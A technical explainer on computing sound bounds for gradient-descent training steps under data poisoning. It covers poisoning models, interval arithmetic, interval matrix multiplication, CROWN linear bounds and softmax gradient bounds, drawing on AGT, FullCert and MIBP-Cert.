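# Bounding one gradient descent step on poisoned training data with intervals and symbolic forms

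## The poisoned training step and what a sound bound promises

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a model's training data to change what the model learns. Neural networks and many simpler models learn by gradient descent. Each step runs some training samples through the model, measures the error, calculates how the error would change if each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) moved slightly, and shifts all the parameters a little to reduce the error. Altered samples can change the size and direction of these shifts. When nobody knows which samples were altered, or how, a single step has many possible outcomes. Several recent methods compute limits that enclose all of them.

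Such limits are appealing because they do not depend on guessing the attack. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) describe the usual defences as an arms race, in which each defence is designed against known attacks and the next attack gets around it. They cite earlier work in which poisoning 1% of the training data was enough to make models misclassify chosen examples. An enclosure covers every alteration within a stated limit, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

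### Where the methods came from

Proofs about poisoned training began with decision trees, which do not learn by gradients. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (2019) used abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that runs a program on whole sets of values at once, to prove that no permitted poisoning attack exists. Its authors knew of no earlier attempt to verify this. Work on gradient descent followed in 2024. In May, *Learning from Uncertain Data* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced ZORRO, a system that runs gradient descent for linear models on all possible versions of a dataset together. In June, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues introduced Abstract Gradient Training (AGT) for neural networks, and Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) introduced another method for neural networks in *FullCert*.

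The June paper on AGT claims the first framework with provable guarantees for models trained on possibly manipulated data, with no change to the model or the learning algorithm. The FullCert paper, also from June, claims the first certifier with deterministic bounds that covers altered training data and altered test inputs together. The claims differ enough for both to hold for neural networks. Read strictly, though, the AGT claim overlaps with ZORRO, which had done something similar for linear regression a month earlier but focused more on missing and erroneous data than on an attacker.

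The first AGT paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) is a longer treatment that added more kinds of tampering and more ways to bound them, and its journal version appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) traces the idea back through a series of small extensions: researchers first verified finished networks, then verified networks whose weights were ranges, and then carried ranges through the gradients, which let them bound training itself. The paper uses AGT for a different purpose, to bound how much worse a model performs on new data than on its training data.

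"Certified training" often means training a model to resist altered *test* inputs, which gives no protection against altered training data. Lorenz and colleagues warn in the FullCert paper that readers may confuse the two. Papers on poisoning use the phrase in both senses. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) use it for protection against poisoning in the subtitle of *MIBP-Cert*, which presents a later method that finds exact parameter ranges for each single step. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) use it in the test-input sense in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*.

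### One step, and two reasons to be unsure of it

Stochastic gradient descent works on a batch of b samples at a time. If θ stands for all the current parameters, the step is

θ′ = θ − (α/b) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_b)

where gᵢ is the per-sample gradient, the gradient of the loss on sample i with respect to the parameters, and α is the learning rate, a small positive number. The computation runs in a fixed order. The forward pass turns each input into a prediction. The loss gradient measures how the error responds to that prediction, and backpropagation carries this measurement backwards through the layers to give gᵢ. Some training procedures then clip gᵢ, cutting off any entry beyond a set size. Averaging over the batch gives the descent direction, and the parameter update subtracts α times that direction from θ.

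A model with a single weight w can illustrate the effect of poisoning. It predicts wx for input x, and its loss is the squared error (wx − y)² against the label y, so the per-sample gradient is 2(wx − y)x. Suppose w starts at 1, the learning rate α is 0.1, and there are two samples, (x, y) = (1, 2) and (2, 3). Their gradients are −2 and −4, the average is −3, and the new weight is 1.3. Suppose someone may also have shifted one of the two labels by up to 0.5. This changes the first sample's gradient by at most 1 or the second's by at most 2. The second label therefore has the larger effect, and the average can lie anywhere from −4 to −2, which puts the new weight between 1.2 and 1.4.

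The next step starts from that range. Even if its batch is clean and holds only the sample (1, 2), the gradient 2(w − 2) can be anything from −1.6 to −1.2, because w is uncertain. Every step after the first therefore has two sources of uncertainty. An adversary may have altered the samples in the current batch, and the current parameters already form a set because the same adversary may have altered earlier batches. AGT, developed by Sosnin and colleagues, accounts for both. Training starts from known parameter values, and each step uses the previous step's enclosure to compute a new one, which has to allow for every combination of reachable parameters and permitted tampering.

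### What the adversary may change

A bound is meaningful only with respect to a poisoning model, the set of changes to the training data that the adversary is assumed able to make. Sosnin and colleagues use three poisoning models in the longer AGT paper.

In the bounded model, the adversary picks up to n samples and shifts each within the limits ‖x − x̃‖ₚ ≤ ε for the input features and ‖y − ỹ‖_q ≤ ν for the label, where the tilde marks the altered version. The subscripts p and q determine how the shift is measured. With p = ∞, the limit applies to each feature separately, so every pixel of an image may move by at most ε. With q = 0, the measure counts changed labels, so ν = 1 lets the adversary replace a label outright. Setting ν = 0 restricts the attack to features, and setting ε = 0 restricts it to labels, as in the example above, where n = 1 and ν = 0.5. For other choices of p, AGT puts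 a box of half-width ε around the permitted inputs, which is safe but includes inputs the adversary can't produce.

In the removal model, the adversary deletes up to n samples. This model also applies when people ask for their data to be withdrawn and the owner of the trained model wants to know how much it could change. In the substitution model, the adversary replaces up to n samples with arbitrary ones. A single arbitrary sample can produce an arbitrarily large gradient, so no finite enclosure exists unless the training procedure clips gradients, and the guarantee then holds only for training that does so.

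FullCert lets the adversary shift the features of every training sample by up to ε, with no budget n. This corresponds to the bounded model with n equal to the size of the dataset and ν = 0. The adversary is strong because it can alter every sample and weak because it cannot change labels, which makes certified results for the two methods hard to compare.

AGT applies the budget n to each batch separately, so it assumes the adversary can alter up to n samples in every batch. With 1,000 samples in ten batches of 100 and n = 5, the enclosure covers an adversary who alters five samples in each batch, or fifty in all. But it does not cover every possible choice of six samples, since all six might be in the same batch. A guarantee against any choice of altered samples across the whole dataset therefore holds only for up to five. Sosnin and colleagues note that if the adversary cannot see the data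 order and the poisoned samples are distributed uniformly at random, statistics can bound how many land in any one batch, though the resulting guarantee holds only with high probability.

### From an enclosure to a certificate

A bound is sound if it contains every value that can occur, though it may contain others too. In the one-weight example, the reachable weights after the first step run from 1.2 to 1.4, so [1.1, 1.5] is a sound bound and [1.25, 1.35] is not. The approach is practical because chaining sound operations gives a sound result. FullCert, by Lorenz and colleagues, breaks training into small operations and replaces each with a version that takes a set of inputs and returns a set containing the true result for every input. If every replacement does this, the bound on the whole training step is sound, and so is the bound on any number of steps in a row.

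What people want to know, however, is usually something about the finished model, such as whether it still classifies a given test sample correctly. Let J(θ) be any measure of harm, for instance the error on that test sample. Write M(D̃) for the parameters that training produces from a tampered dataset D̃, and let Θ be a set known to contain M(D̃) for every D̃ that the poisoning model permits. Then

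max over permitted datasets of J(M(D̃)) ≤ max over θ in Θ of J(θ).

The inequality holds because every permitted dataset leads to some θ in Θ, so the maximum on the right covers every parameter vector reached on the left and possibly more. Both AGT papers rely on it, and *MIBP-Cert* uses a counterpart for classification, certifying a test sample if every parameter vector inside the bounds assigns it the correct label. The inequality replaces a search over an enormous collection of datasets, each requiring its own training run, with a search over one region of parameter space. Searching that region exactly is still hard for a neural network, so in practice a standard test-time certifier computes an upper bound on the right-hand side, which adds some further looseness.

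A sound but loose bound can fail to certify a true property, but it never certifies a false one. Suppose we want to prove that the one-weight model predicts more than 2.3 for the input 2. The property holds, because the true predictions run from 2.4 to 2.8. However, the sound bound [1.1, 1.5] implies only that the prediction is at least 2.2, so we get no certificate. A method that sometimes fails in this way is *incomplete*; a complete one would confirm the property whenever it is true. The unsound bound [1.25, 1.35] is dangerous because it would "prove" that the prediction never falls below 2.5, although the adversary can bring it down to 2.4.

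Completeness takes a lot of computation. *MIBP-Cert* cites a result that finding tight bounds on the final trained network is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem in a class that contains NP and is probably larger. In 2026, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues introduced a sound and complete method that writes all of training and testing as one optimization problem, and they demonstrated it on small linear models. They class AGT and MIBP-Cert as sound but incomplete because both relax the set of reachable parameters from one step to the next.

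To guarantee sound bounds, a program must round each lower limit down and each upper limit up. FullCert uses PyTorch, a standard deep-learning library that doesn't support this. FullCert acknowledges that rounding could in principle invalidate a bound, but judges the effect negligible. That seems reasonable for certificates that hold by a wide margin, but less so for one that holds only by the last decimal place.

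### What stays fixed

AGT assumes that poisoning does not change the initial parameters, the order in which training visits the samples, or the hyperparameters (learning rate, batch size, number of steps). An altered sample takes the original's place in the same batch. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues make the same assumptions about initial parameters and order, and say that AGT, FullCert and MIBP-Cert share them. They explain that each guarantee therefore applies to only one random seed.

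So a certificate for one training run does not carry over to a second run of the same program with a new seed, even on identical data. Nor does it cover an adversary who can reorder the data. Less obviously, it does not cover a developer who tries several learning rates and keeps the one that works best on data the adversary has touched, because the adversary has then influenced a hyperparameter. Sosnin and colleagues say that AGT could relax its assumptions, with more computation and looser bounds. The guarantees do not limit what the adversary knows, so they hold even against someone who has seen the model, the data, the order and the seed, and who plans accordingly.

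### Interval arithmetic and its blind spot

The simplest enclosure is an interval, a lower and an upper limit for each number separately. Intervals for all the parameters together form a box. Ramon Moore worked out the arithmetic of intervals in the 1960s, and it needs only a few rules:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- [a, b] × [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products ac, ad, bc and bd

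Subtraction pairs the lower limit of one interval with the upper limit of the other, because a difference is smallest when the number subtracted is largest. With [2, 4] and [−3, 2], the sum is [−1, 6], the difference is [0, 7] and the product is [−12, 8]. An increasing function needs to be evaluated only at the two ends of the interval. One example is the ReLU, which many networks use and which replaces negative numbers with zero. According to Sosnin and colleagues, each operation AGT needs, including interval matrix multiplication, takes at most four times as much computation as the ordinary version. Both AGT and FullCert started with intervals mainly because they require so little computation.

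The rules give exact ranges when the two quantities vary independently, but often they do not. If x is in [0, 1], then x − x is always 0, but the subtraction rule gives [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1]. Two intervals with the same limits might describe one quantity or two unrelated ones, and the rule has to allow for the second case. This problem is called dependency loss. *Verified Real Number Calculations* (2007), a paper on an interval library for computer-checked proofs, shows how it prevents proofs of even trivial claims: for the same x, the rules give [−1, 2] for 2x − x, which is too wide to prove that the expression is never negative.

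Even with a weak adversary and small intervals, the problem does not fade in relative terms. Stolfi and de Figueiredo (2003), in *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic*, evaluate x(10 − x) for x in [3, 5] and get [15, 35], five times as wide as the true range [21, 25]. Narrowing x to [3.9, 4.1] gives a much smaller interval that is still five times too wide. They add that these overestimation factors tend to multiply in a chain of computations.

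A training step uses the same variables several times. All the weights enter both the forward pass and the update, and most also enter backpropagation. Inputs recur too. In the one-weight model at w = 1, suppose the adversary can move the input of the sample (1, 2) anywhere in [0.5, 1.5] but cannot change the label. The gradient is 2(x − 2)x, which ranges over [−2, −1.5]. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as independent, so it multiplies [−1.5, −0.5] by [0.5, 1.5], doubles the result, and returns [−4.5, −0.5]. This is eight times as wide as the true range, before any averaging or updating. In *MIBP-Cert*, Lorenz and colleagues name this failure to preserve dependencies as one of the two main weaknesses of interval bounds for training.

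A symbolic bound, such as an affine form, represents each uncertain quantity as a formula in shared unknowns. Unlike an interval, it preserves information about which quantities vary together. For example, if x = 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is an unknown number between −1 and 1, then x − x is exactly zero because the terms cancel.

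## Bounding the forward pass when inputs and weights are both uncertain

The forward pass comes first in the training step, so loose bounds here also loosen the bounds on the loss gradient, the backward pass and the new parameters. Certifiers for trained networks also bound a forward pass, usually to check whether a small change to a test input could change the prediction, but their weights are fixed numbers. In poisoned training, earlier batches may already have shifted the weights, so each layer multiplies uncertain inputs by uncertain weights.

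### One layer at a time

Layer k of a standard network computes

ẑ⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾ z⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾ and z⁽ᵏ⁾ = σ(ẑ⁽ᵏ⁾)

where W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of added constants called biases, and σ is an activation function such as the ReLU. The numbers ẑ are the pre-activations and the numbers z are the activations. The recursion starts from the input, z⁽⁰⁾ = x, and the pre-activations of the last layer are the network's output.

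If the weights are fixed and the layer's inputs lie in a box with centres m and radii r, the first of these formulas gives pre-activation ranges with centres Wm + b and radii |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries. Each pre-activation's range is exact when taken alone.

Uncertain weights add two terms. Suppose a weight has centre m_w and radius r_w, and the activation it multiplies has centre m_z and radius r_z. Their product can differ from m_w·m_z by as much as

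|m_w|·r_z + r_w·|m_z| + r_w·r_z

The first term also appears in ordinary robustness checking. The second comes from uncertainty in the weight alone, so it arises even on a clean sample, and it adds up across a wide layer. If a neuron has 100 inputs that all equal exactly 1, and each weight may be off by 0.01, the pre-activation may be off by 1. The third term appears only when the weight and the activation are both uncertain.

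At the first step the weights are still exact, so only the input can be uncertain and the forward pass is an ordinary robustness check. From the second step on, AGT needs two versions of the forward pass for each sample under the bounded model. One lets only the weights vary, for the case where the adversary doesn't change the sample. The other lets both the weights and the input vary. Removal and substitution need only the first version, and so does an attack restricted to labels, because the label isn't used until the loss. Sosnin and colleagues find that, for this reason, feature poisoning loosens the bounds in regression more than label poisoning of the same size.

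The interval version of the recursion replaces each operation with its interval counterpart:

[ẑ⁽ᵏ⁾] = [W⁽ᵏ⁾] ⊗ [z⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾] ⊕ [b⁽ᵏ⁾] and [z⁽ᵏ⁾] = σ([ẑ⁽ᵏ⁾])

Here ⊗ and ⊕ stand for interval matrix multiplication and addition. The ReLU activation is easy to bound because it only has to be applied to the two endpoints of an interval. For example, it maps [−2, 3] to [0, 3], leaves [1, 3] unchanged, and maps [−3, −1] to the single value 0. FullCert treats decreasing functions the same way, but swaps the two resulting limits.

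The product is harder to bound. Lorenz and colleagues use intervals in FullCert partly for speed and partly because intervals are easy to multiply, while multiplying two more general shapes, such as polytopes, is not straightforward.

### Multiplying two interval matrices

The most direct method applies the endpoint rule to each pair of entries, taking the smallest and largest of four products, and then adds the bounds. Each weight and activation appears only once in each sum, so the sum has no dependency loss. According to *On the Exponentiation of Interval Matrices* (2009), the result is the smallest interval matrix that contains every possible product, though it also contains matrices that no choice of the two factors can produce.

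The entry-by-entry method is slow. Rump (2011), in *Fast Interval Matrix Multiplication*, found that it took about 1,240 times as long as one ordinary matrix product for matrices of dimension 1,000. It has to switch the processor between rounding down and rounding up at every operation, and it cannot use the tuned library routines that make ordinary products fast.

FullCert uses a much faster method, which Rump published in *Fast and Parallel Interval Arithmetic* (1999). It stores each interval matrix as a matrix of centres m and a matrix of radii r, and encloses the product of A and B by

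centre: m_A m_B

radius: (|m_A| + r_A) r_B + r_A |m_B|

The radius is the three-term sum from above with two terms merged to save a multiplication. Each term is an ordinary matrix product, so library routines can compute it. The method needs four such products, because proper rounding requires computing the centre twice, once rounded down and once rounded up. In the 2011 timings, it took 4.7 times as long as an ordinary product at dimension 1,000. In more recent timings from the Institute for Reliable Computing in Hamburg, which Rump heads, it took 0.92 seconds at dimension 2,000, compared with 0.24 for an ordinary product.

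The formula loses some precision. For [0, 2] times [0, 2], both centres and both radii are 1, so the formula gives centre 1 and radius (1 + 1)·1 + 1·1 = 3. The result is [−2, 4], but the exact range is [0, 4]. The factors can be written as 1 + s and 1 + t, with s and t between −1 and 1, so their product is 1 + s + t + st. When s = t = 1, the last three terms each add 1, and the product rises from 1 to 4. When s = t = −1, st is still +1 and cancels part of the decrease, so the product falls only to 0. An interval centred at 1 that includes 4 must also extend down to −2.

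Rump proved in 1999 that, if rounding is ignored, the result is never more than 1.5 times as wide as necessary, for single numbers and for whole matrices. The example reaches this limit. The limit is much lower for narrow intervals. If the radii in one matrix are at most a fraction e of the size of their centres, and those in the other at most a fraction f, the factor is at most 1 + ef/(e + f). With e = f = 0.01, the result is at most 0.5% too wide. If the weights are fixed, one of the fractions is zero and the result is exact. However, intervals that contain zero count as having a fraction of 1, and very little poisoning can make the interval for a weight close to zero contain zero.

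Even a moderate overestimate can matter if it moves a bound across zero. For example, the exact range of [1, 3] times [1, 3] is [1, 9], but Rump's formula gives [−1, 9]. Applying a ReLU raises the lower bound to 0, so the activation's range is only slightly too wide. However, the bounds now allow the neuron to be inactive when it is actually always active, and backpropagation has to account for both cases.

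*Efficient implementation of interval matrix multiplication* (Nguyen, 2010) offers a compromise. It splits each uncertain entry of the first matrix into an interval centred on zero and another that does not cross zero. For example, [−2, 5] becomes [−2, 2] plus [0, 3]. Multiplying each part exactly takes little computation, and the sum of the two results is at most 4 − 2√2 (about 1.17) times as wide as the exact product. The method takes nine ordinary matrix products. A later version by Nguyen and Nathalie Revol, which Rump describes in the 2011 paper, takes seven and has the same bound on the width.

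| Method | Cost, in ordinary matrix products | Worst widening | [0, 2] × [0, 2] | [−2, 5] × [−2, 5] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint rule, entry by entry | 800 to 1,300 in measured time | none | [0, 4] | [−10, 25] |
| Rump | 4 | 1.5 | [−2, 4] | [−20.5, 25] |
| Nguyen | 9 | about 1.17 | [0, 4] | [−16, 25] |
| Nguyen and Revol | 7 | about 1.17 | [0, 4] | [−16, 25] |

Nguyen, Revol and Théveny (2012), in *Tradeoffs between Accuracy and Efficiency for Optimized and Parallel Interval Matrix Multiplication*, confirmed that running time grows roughly with the number of matrix products once the matrix dimension exceeds about 500. They also found that each extra product adds rounding error, so the theoretical factors do not determine which method is tightest in practice. Sosnin and colleagues' longer paper cites both Rump's and Nguyen's algorithms, but its fourfold limit on the computation needed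 for interval operations fits Rump's algorithm and not Nguyen's general one.

In a ReLU network, though, most layers can have exact products for the price of Rump's. Nguyen shows that four ordinary products are enough for an exact result when one of the matrices has no negative entries, and activations that have passed through a ReLU are never negative. If they lie between z_L and z_U, and the weights between W_L and W_U, the weighted sums lie between

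W_L⁺ z_L + W_L⁻ z_U and W_U⁺ z_U + W_U⁻ z_L

where W⁺ keeps only the positive entries of W and W⁻ only the negative ones. The first layer can use the same formula if its inputs cannot be negative, as with pixel brightness.

### Exact products, loose result

Exact products do not make the forward pass exact. Lorenz and colleagues illustrate this in *MIBP-Cert* with a network that has two inputs, two hidden units, one output and no biases. The training sample is (1, 1), and the adversary can move each input by up to 1, so x₁ and x₂ each lie in [0, 2]. The weights are still exact. The first hidden unit has weights 1 and 1, the second has 1 and −1, and the output weights are −1 and 1, so the network computes

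−ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Interval arithmetic bounds x₁ + x₂ by [0, 4], which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and x₁ − x₂ by [−2, 2], which the ReLU turns into [0, 2]. The output therefore lies in −[0, 4] + [0, 2] = [−4, 2].

The true range is [−4, 0]. The output is never positive because it simplifies to −2x₂ when x₁ is at least x₂, and to −(x₁ + x₂) otherwise, when the second unit is off.

Each step of the interval calculation was exact, so the error must come from combining the steps. An output of 2 requires the first hidden unit to be 0 while the second is 2. The first unit is 0 only if both inputs are 0, and the second is 2 only if x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, in which case the first unit is also 2. The two units depend on the same inputs, but the intervals do not represent this dependence. The pairs of values that the units can take fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 0). The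 box around it, [0, 4] by [0, 2], has twice the area, and the impossible output comes from the box's corner at (0, 2). This error is wrapping, and a better multiplication method would not remove it.

From the second training step on, the weights are uncertain too. Suppose every weight in this network may be off by 0.1 in either direction. The largest true output is now 0.8, which the adversary reaches with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0 and the most favourable weights, and the smallest is −4.84. Three calculations compare as follows:

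| | Output range | Width |
|---|---|---|
| True range | [−4.84, 0.8] | 5.64 |
| Intervals with exact products | [−4.84, 2.42] | 7.26 |
| Intervals with Rump's products | [−5.08, 3.08] | 8.16 |

Rump's shortcut adds 0.9 to the width, and ignoring the fact that the hidden units share inputs adds 1.62. In this network, at least, a matrix product that takes more computation would fix only the smaller problem. Fixing the larger one requires a bound that tracks how the hidden units' values depend on those inputs. Zonotopes and exact encodings do this in different ways, and CROWN does some of it with less computation than exact encoding.

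### Bounding the output by straight lines

CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018 for networks with fixed weights, bounds each output from above and below by linear functions of the network's input. The only obstacle to writing the output as a linear function is the activation functions, so CROWN replaces each of them with two straight lines. If a pre-activation z is sure to lie between l and u, the lines satisfy

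α_L (z + β_L) ≤ σ(z) ≤ α_U (z + β_U)

for every z in that range. For a ReLU with l below zero and u above it, the upper line runs from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u), which gives α_U = u/(u − l) and β_U = −l. The lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. If the whole range lies on one side of zero, the ReLU is itself a straight line there and nothing is lost.

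CROWN then works backwards from the output. To bound the output from above, it substitutes the upper line for each hidden unit with a positive weight, because a larger activation raises the output. It substitutes the lower line where the weight is negative, because a larger activation then lowers the output. It repeats this layer by layer until only the network's inputs are left, then uses the input in the box that makes the bound largest.

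In the small network with exact weights, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the first ReLU drops out. The second has l = −2 and u = 2, which makes its upper line ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1. Substituting gives

output ≤ −(x₁ + x₂) + ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1 = −½x₁ − 1½x₂ + 1

This is at most 1 over the box. The lower bound is −4, so CROWN gives [−4, 1]. Its upper bound is halfway between the interval bound and the true maximum. It is tighter than the interval bound because x₁ appears in both hidden units and its two contributions partly cancel before the maximum is taken. The remaining error is the gap between the ReLU and its upper line.

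### When the sign of a weight is unknown

CROWN chooses between the two lines by the sign of a weight, but an interval weight can include both positive and negative values. Suppose the weight on a hidden unit lies in [−0.1, 0.3]. An upper bound on the output requires the unit's upper line if the true weight is 0.3, but that line would give a number that is too low if the true weight is −0.1, so neither line is safe for the whole interval.

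Sosnin and colleagues extend CROWN to this case in the first AGT paper, and the appendix of its June 2026 revision contains the full statement. They note that earlier work had already combined linear bounds with interval weights, to guard certificates against rounding errors. For a network with m layers whose weights and biases lie in known intervals, they bound output j using two functions:

upper: Λⱼ⁽⁰⁾ x + Σₖ Λⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ (b⁽ᵏ⁾ + Δⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾)

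lower: Ωⱼ⁽⁰⁾ x + Σₖ Ωⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ (b⁽ᵏ⁾ + Θⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾)

The sums run over layers 1 to m. The coefficients Λ and Ω describe how strongly the output depends on each earlier quantity, and Δ and Θ hold the offsets of the straight lines. Λ and Ω are intervals because the weights are intervals. By the proposition, for every input in the box, the output is at most the largest value of the upper function and at least the smallest value of the lower function, as the coefficients and biases range over their intervals. Interval arithmetic computes both limits directly.

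The coefficients come from a backward recursion. For the upper bound it starts with Λ⁽ᵐ⁾ equal to the identity matrix and continues with

Λ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ = (Λ⁽ᵏ⁾ ⊗ W⁽ᵏ⁾) ⊙ λ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The product in parentheses gives an interval coefficient for each neuron of layer k − 1. Its sign decides the slope λ and the offset Δ for that neuron:

| Interval coefficient | What the upper bound uses |
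|---|---|
| Entirely positive | the upper line: λ = α_U, Δ = β_U |
| Entirely negative | the lower line: λ = α_L, Δ = β_L |
| Contains zero | a fixed numerical bound on the neuron, with no line |

The lower bound uses the opposite line in the first two cases. The network's input has no activation function, so λ is 1 there. The last layer has no offset because nothing follows it.

In the third case, the paper's formulas set λ to 0 and put the neuron's upper limit u into Δ. Taken literally, the zero slope makes the neuron's entry in Λ zero, which also cancels the term containing u, so the neuron would contribute nothing. If its coefficient lies in [−0.1, 0.3] and its activation in [0, 2], it can add up to 0.6 to the output, so the bound would be unsound. The paper's prose describes the correct procedure, which is to replace the neuron's lines with a concrete bound. Here the neuron should contribute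 the constant interval [−0.1, 0.3] ⊗ [0, 2] = [−0.2, 0.6].

A neuron treated this way loses its connection to the inputs, just as it would under plain intervals. This can happen even when no weight interval contains zero, because the coefficients in deeper networks are sums of products. For instance, [−1.21, −0.81] + [0.81, 1.21] is [−0.4, 0.4], which contains zero although neither term does. As the weight intervals widen, more neurons lose this connection and CROWN behaves more like interval arithmetic.

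### Forwards or backwards

When several matrices are multiplied together, the order in which the multiplications are done doesn't affect the result if the weights are fixed, but it can if they are intervals. Interval bound propagation (IBP) and CROWN use different orders. IBP multiplies the input by the first layer's weights, then the result by the second layer's, and so on. CROWN starts with the last layer's weights and works back to the input.

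IBP works forwards and ignores the fact that all hidden units share the same inputs, while CROWN works backwards and ignores the fact that the same later weight appears in the coefficient of every input. Suppose a hidden unit computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with both inputs exactly 1, w₁ in [0.9, 1.1] and w₂ in [−1.1, −0.9], and the output multiplies this by a weight v in [0.9, 1.1]. We leave out the ReLU to isolate the effect of the order. Forwards, the sum lies in [−0.2, 0.2] and the output in [−0.22, 0.22], which is exact. Backwards, vw₁ lies in [0.81, 1.21] and vw₂ in [−1.21, −0.81], so the bound on their sum is [−0.4, 0.4], which is looser because it allows v to be large in one product and small in the other.

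The same happens in the small network when each weight may be off by 0.1. CROWN lowers the upper limit from 2.42 to 1.21, much closer to the true 0.8. The lower limit depends on which lower line CROWN uses for the second ReLU. A line with slope 0 gives the correct −4.84, but one with slope 1 gives −5.64, which is worse than intervals. With exact weights, every slope between 0 and 1 gave −4.

The extended CROWN is not always tighter than IBP. Sosnin and colleagues compared the average width of the parameter intervals at the end of training on a regression task with household electricity data. CROWN was tighter for deeper networks, and IBP could be tighter for shallow, wide ones. The order of multiplication would suggest this, since a wide layer makes each later weight occur more times, and CROWN bounds those occurrences as if they could vary independently. In their other experiments, they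 run both methods at every training step and keep the higher of the two lower limits and the lower of the two upper limits. This is sound because the true value lies inside both intervals. In the small network, combining the intervals this way gives [−4.84, 1.21] whichever slope CROWN uses.

Running both CROWN and IBP takes much more computation than running IBP alone. For a batch of b samples and a network of m layers with n neurons each, the number of operations in IBP grows as b·m·n², like ordinary training. CROWN carries a matrix of coefficients backwards instead of a single box forwards, so passing one layer takes on the order of n³ operations. It also needs limits l and u for every hidden layer before it can draw the lines, and computing those limits takes a separate backward run from each layer. Original CROWN therefore takes on the order of m²n³ operations per sample, and interval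 weights multiply this by at most four. Ignoring constant factors, CROWN takes about m·n times as many operations as IBP, or 300 times as many for three layers of 100 neurons.

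## Bounding the loss gradient and backpropagation

The forward pass produces an interval for each network output. The loss function is the first factor that determines how much of the looseness in these intervals carries over to the gradient bounds.

### Squared error and hinge loss

For the squared error (ŷ − y)², where ŷ is the output and y the label, the gradient is 2(ŷ − y). Its interval version is

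[∂L/∂ŷ] = 2([ŷ] ⊖ [y])

where ⊖ stands for interval subtraction. An adversary who can shift the label by up to ν widens this interval by 2ν on each side. The forward pass doesn't use the label, so the two terms vary independently within a step, and the subtraction adds no looseness of its own.

All the looseness of [ŷ] carries over to the bounds on the loss gradient. For the small network from the previous section, which computes −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) from inputs in [0, 2], the true output range is [−4, 0], but intervals give [−4, 2]. With a target of 1, the true gradient lies in [−10, −2], because the output is always below the target. Intervals give [−10, 2], which allows for outputs above the target that never occur.

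The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yŷ), uses the labels −1 and 1, and penalises any output that isn't on the correct side of zero by at least 1. Its gradient is −y if yŷ is below 1, and 0 otherwise. For the label 1, the bound is −1 if the whole output interval lies below 1, 0 if none of it does, and [−1, 0] otherwise. *MIBP-Cert* uses this loss for its small network. There the true gradient is −1, and the interval output [−4, 2] gives [−1, 0], which is too wide but contains no positive values. Unlike the squared-error gradient, the hinge gradient can't change sign or exceed 1 in size as long as the label is clean, however loose the forward bounds are.

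If the adversary can flip the label, the gradient may be −1 or 1, so the safe interval is [−1, 1]. The appendix of the longer AGT paper by Sosnin and colleagues sets the label interval to [0, 1] for this case, which doesn't fit labels of −1 and 1. Taken literally, that interval would confine the gradient to [−1, 0] and miss the value 1, which a sample relabelled as −1 can produce.

In classification, flipping a label widens the bounds far more than a small shift in the features, because a flip moves the label across its whole range. Sosnin and colleagues trained a network with 128 hidden neurons on a toy dataset of two interleaved arcs. The bounds were about as wide when the adversary could flip 5 labels per batch as when it could shift the features of 200 samples.

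### Softmax probabilities in closed form

A classifier with several classes has one output per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(ŷᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ŷⱼ)

The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is −log of the predicted probability of the labelled class. Its gradient with respect to the logits is p − y, where p is the list of predicted probabilities and y is a list with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Bounding this gradient therefore reduces to bounding the probabilities.

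The obvious bound on a softmax probability divides the smallest numerator by the largest denominator for the lower limit, and the largest numerator by the smallest denominator for the upper limit. With ten logits that all lie in [−1, 1], this gives [0.014, 0.739] for each probability. With logits in [−2, 2], the upper limit would be 5.46, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Lorenz and colleagues reject this bound in the FullCert paper because it suffers from dependency loss, as ŷᵢ appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

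Dividing the numerator and the denominator by exp(ŷᵢ) removes the repetition:

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(ŷⱼ − ŷᵢ)), summing over all j other than i

This expression rises with ŷᵢ and falls with every other logit. It is smallest when ŷᵢ is at its lower limit and all the others are at their upper limits, and largest in the opposite case:

lower: 1 / (1 + Σ exp(ŷⱼᵁ − ŷᵢᴸ))

upper: 1 / (1 + Σ exp(ŷⱼᴸ − ŷᵢᵁ))

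For ten logits in [−1, 1], each softmax probability lies between 1/(1 + 9e²) ≈ 0.015 and 1/(1 + 9e⁻²) ≈ 0.451. Both AGT and FullCert bound softmax probabilities this way. If the logits can vary independently, this is the tightest possible interval for a single probability, because some choice of logits reaches each limit.

With a clean label, the gradient for the labelled class lies in [−0.985, −0.549] and the gradient for each other class lies in [0.015, 0.451], so the sign of every gradient is known. If the adversary can replace the label with any other label, the interval for every class becomes [−0.985, 0.451].

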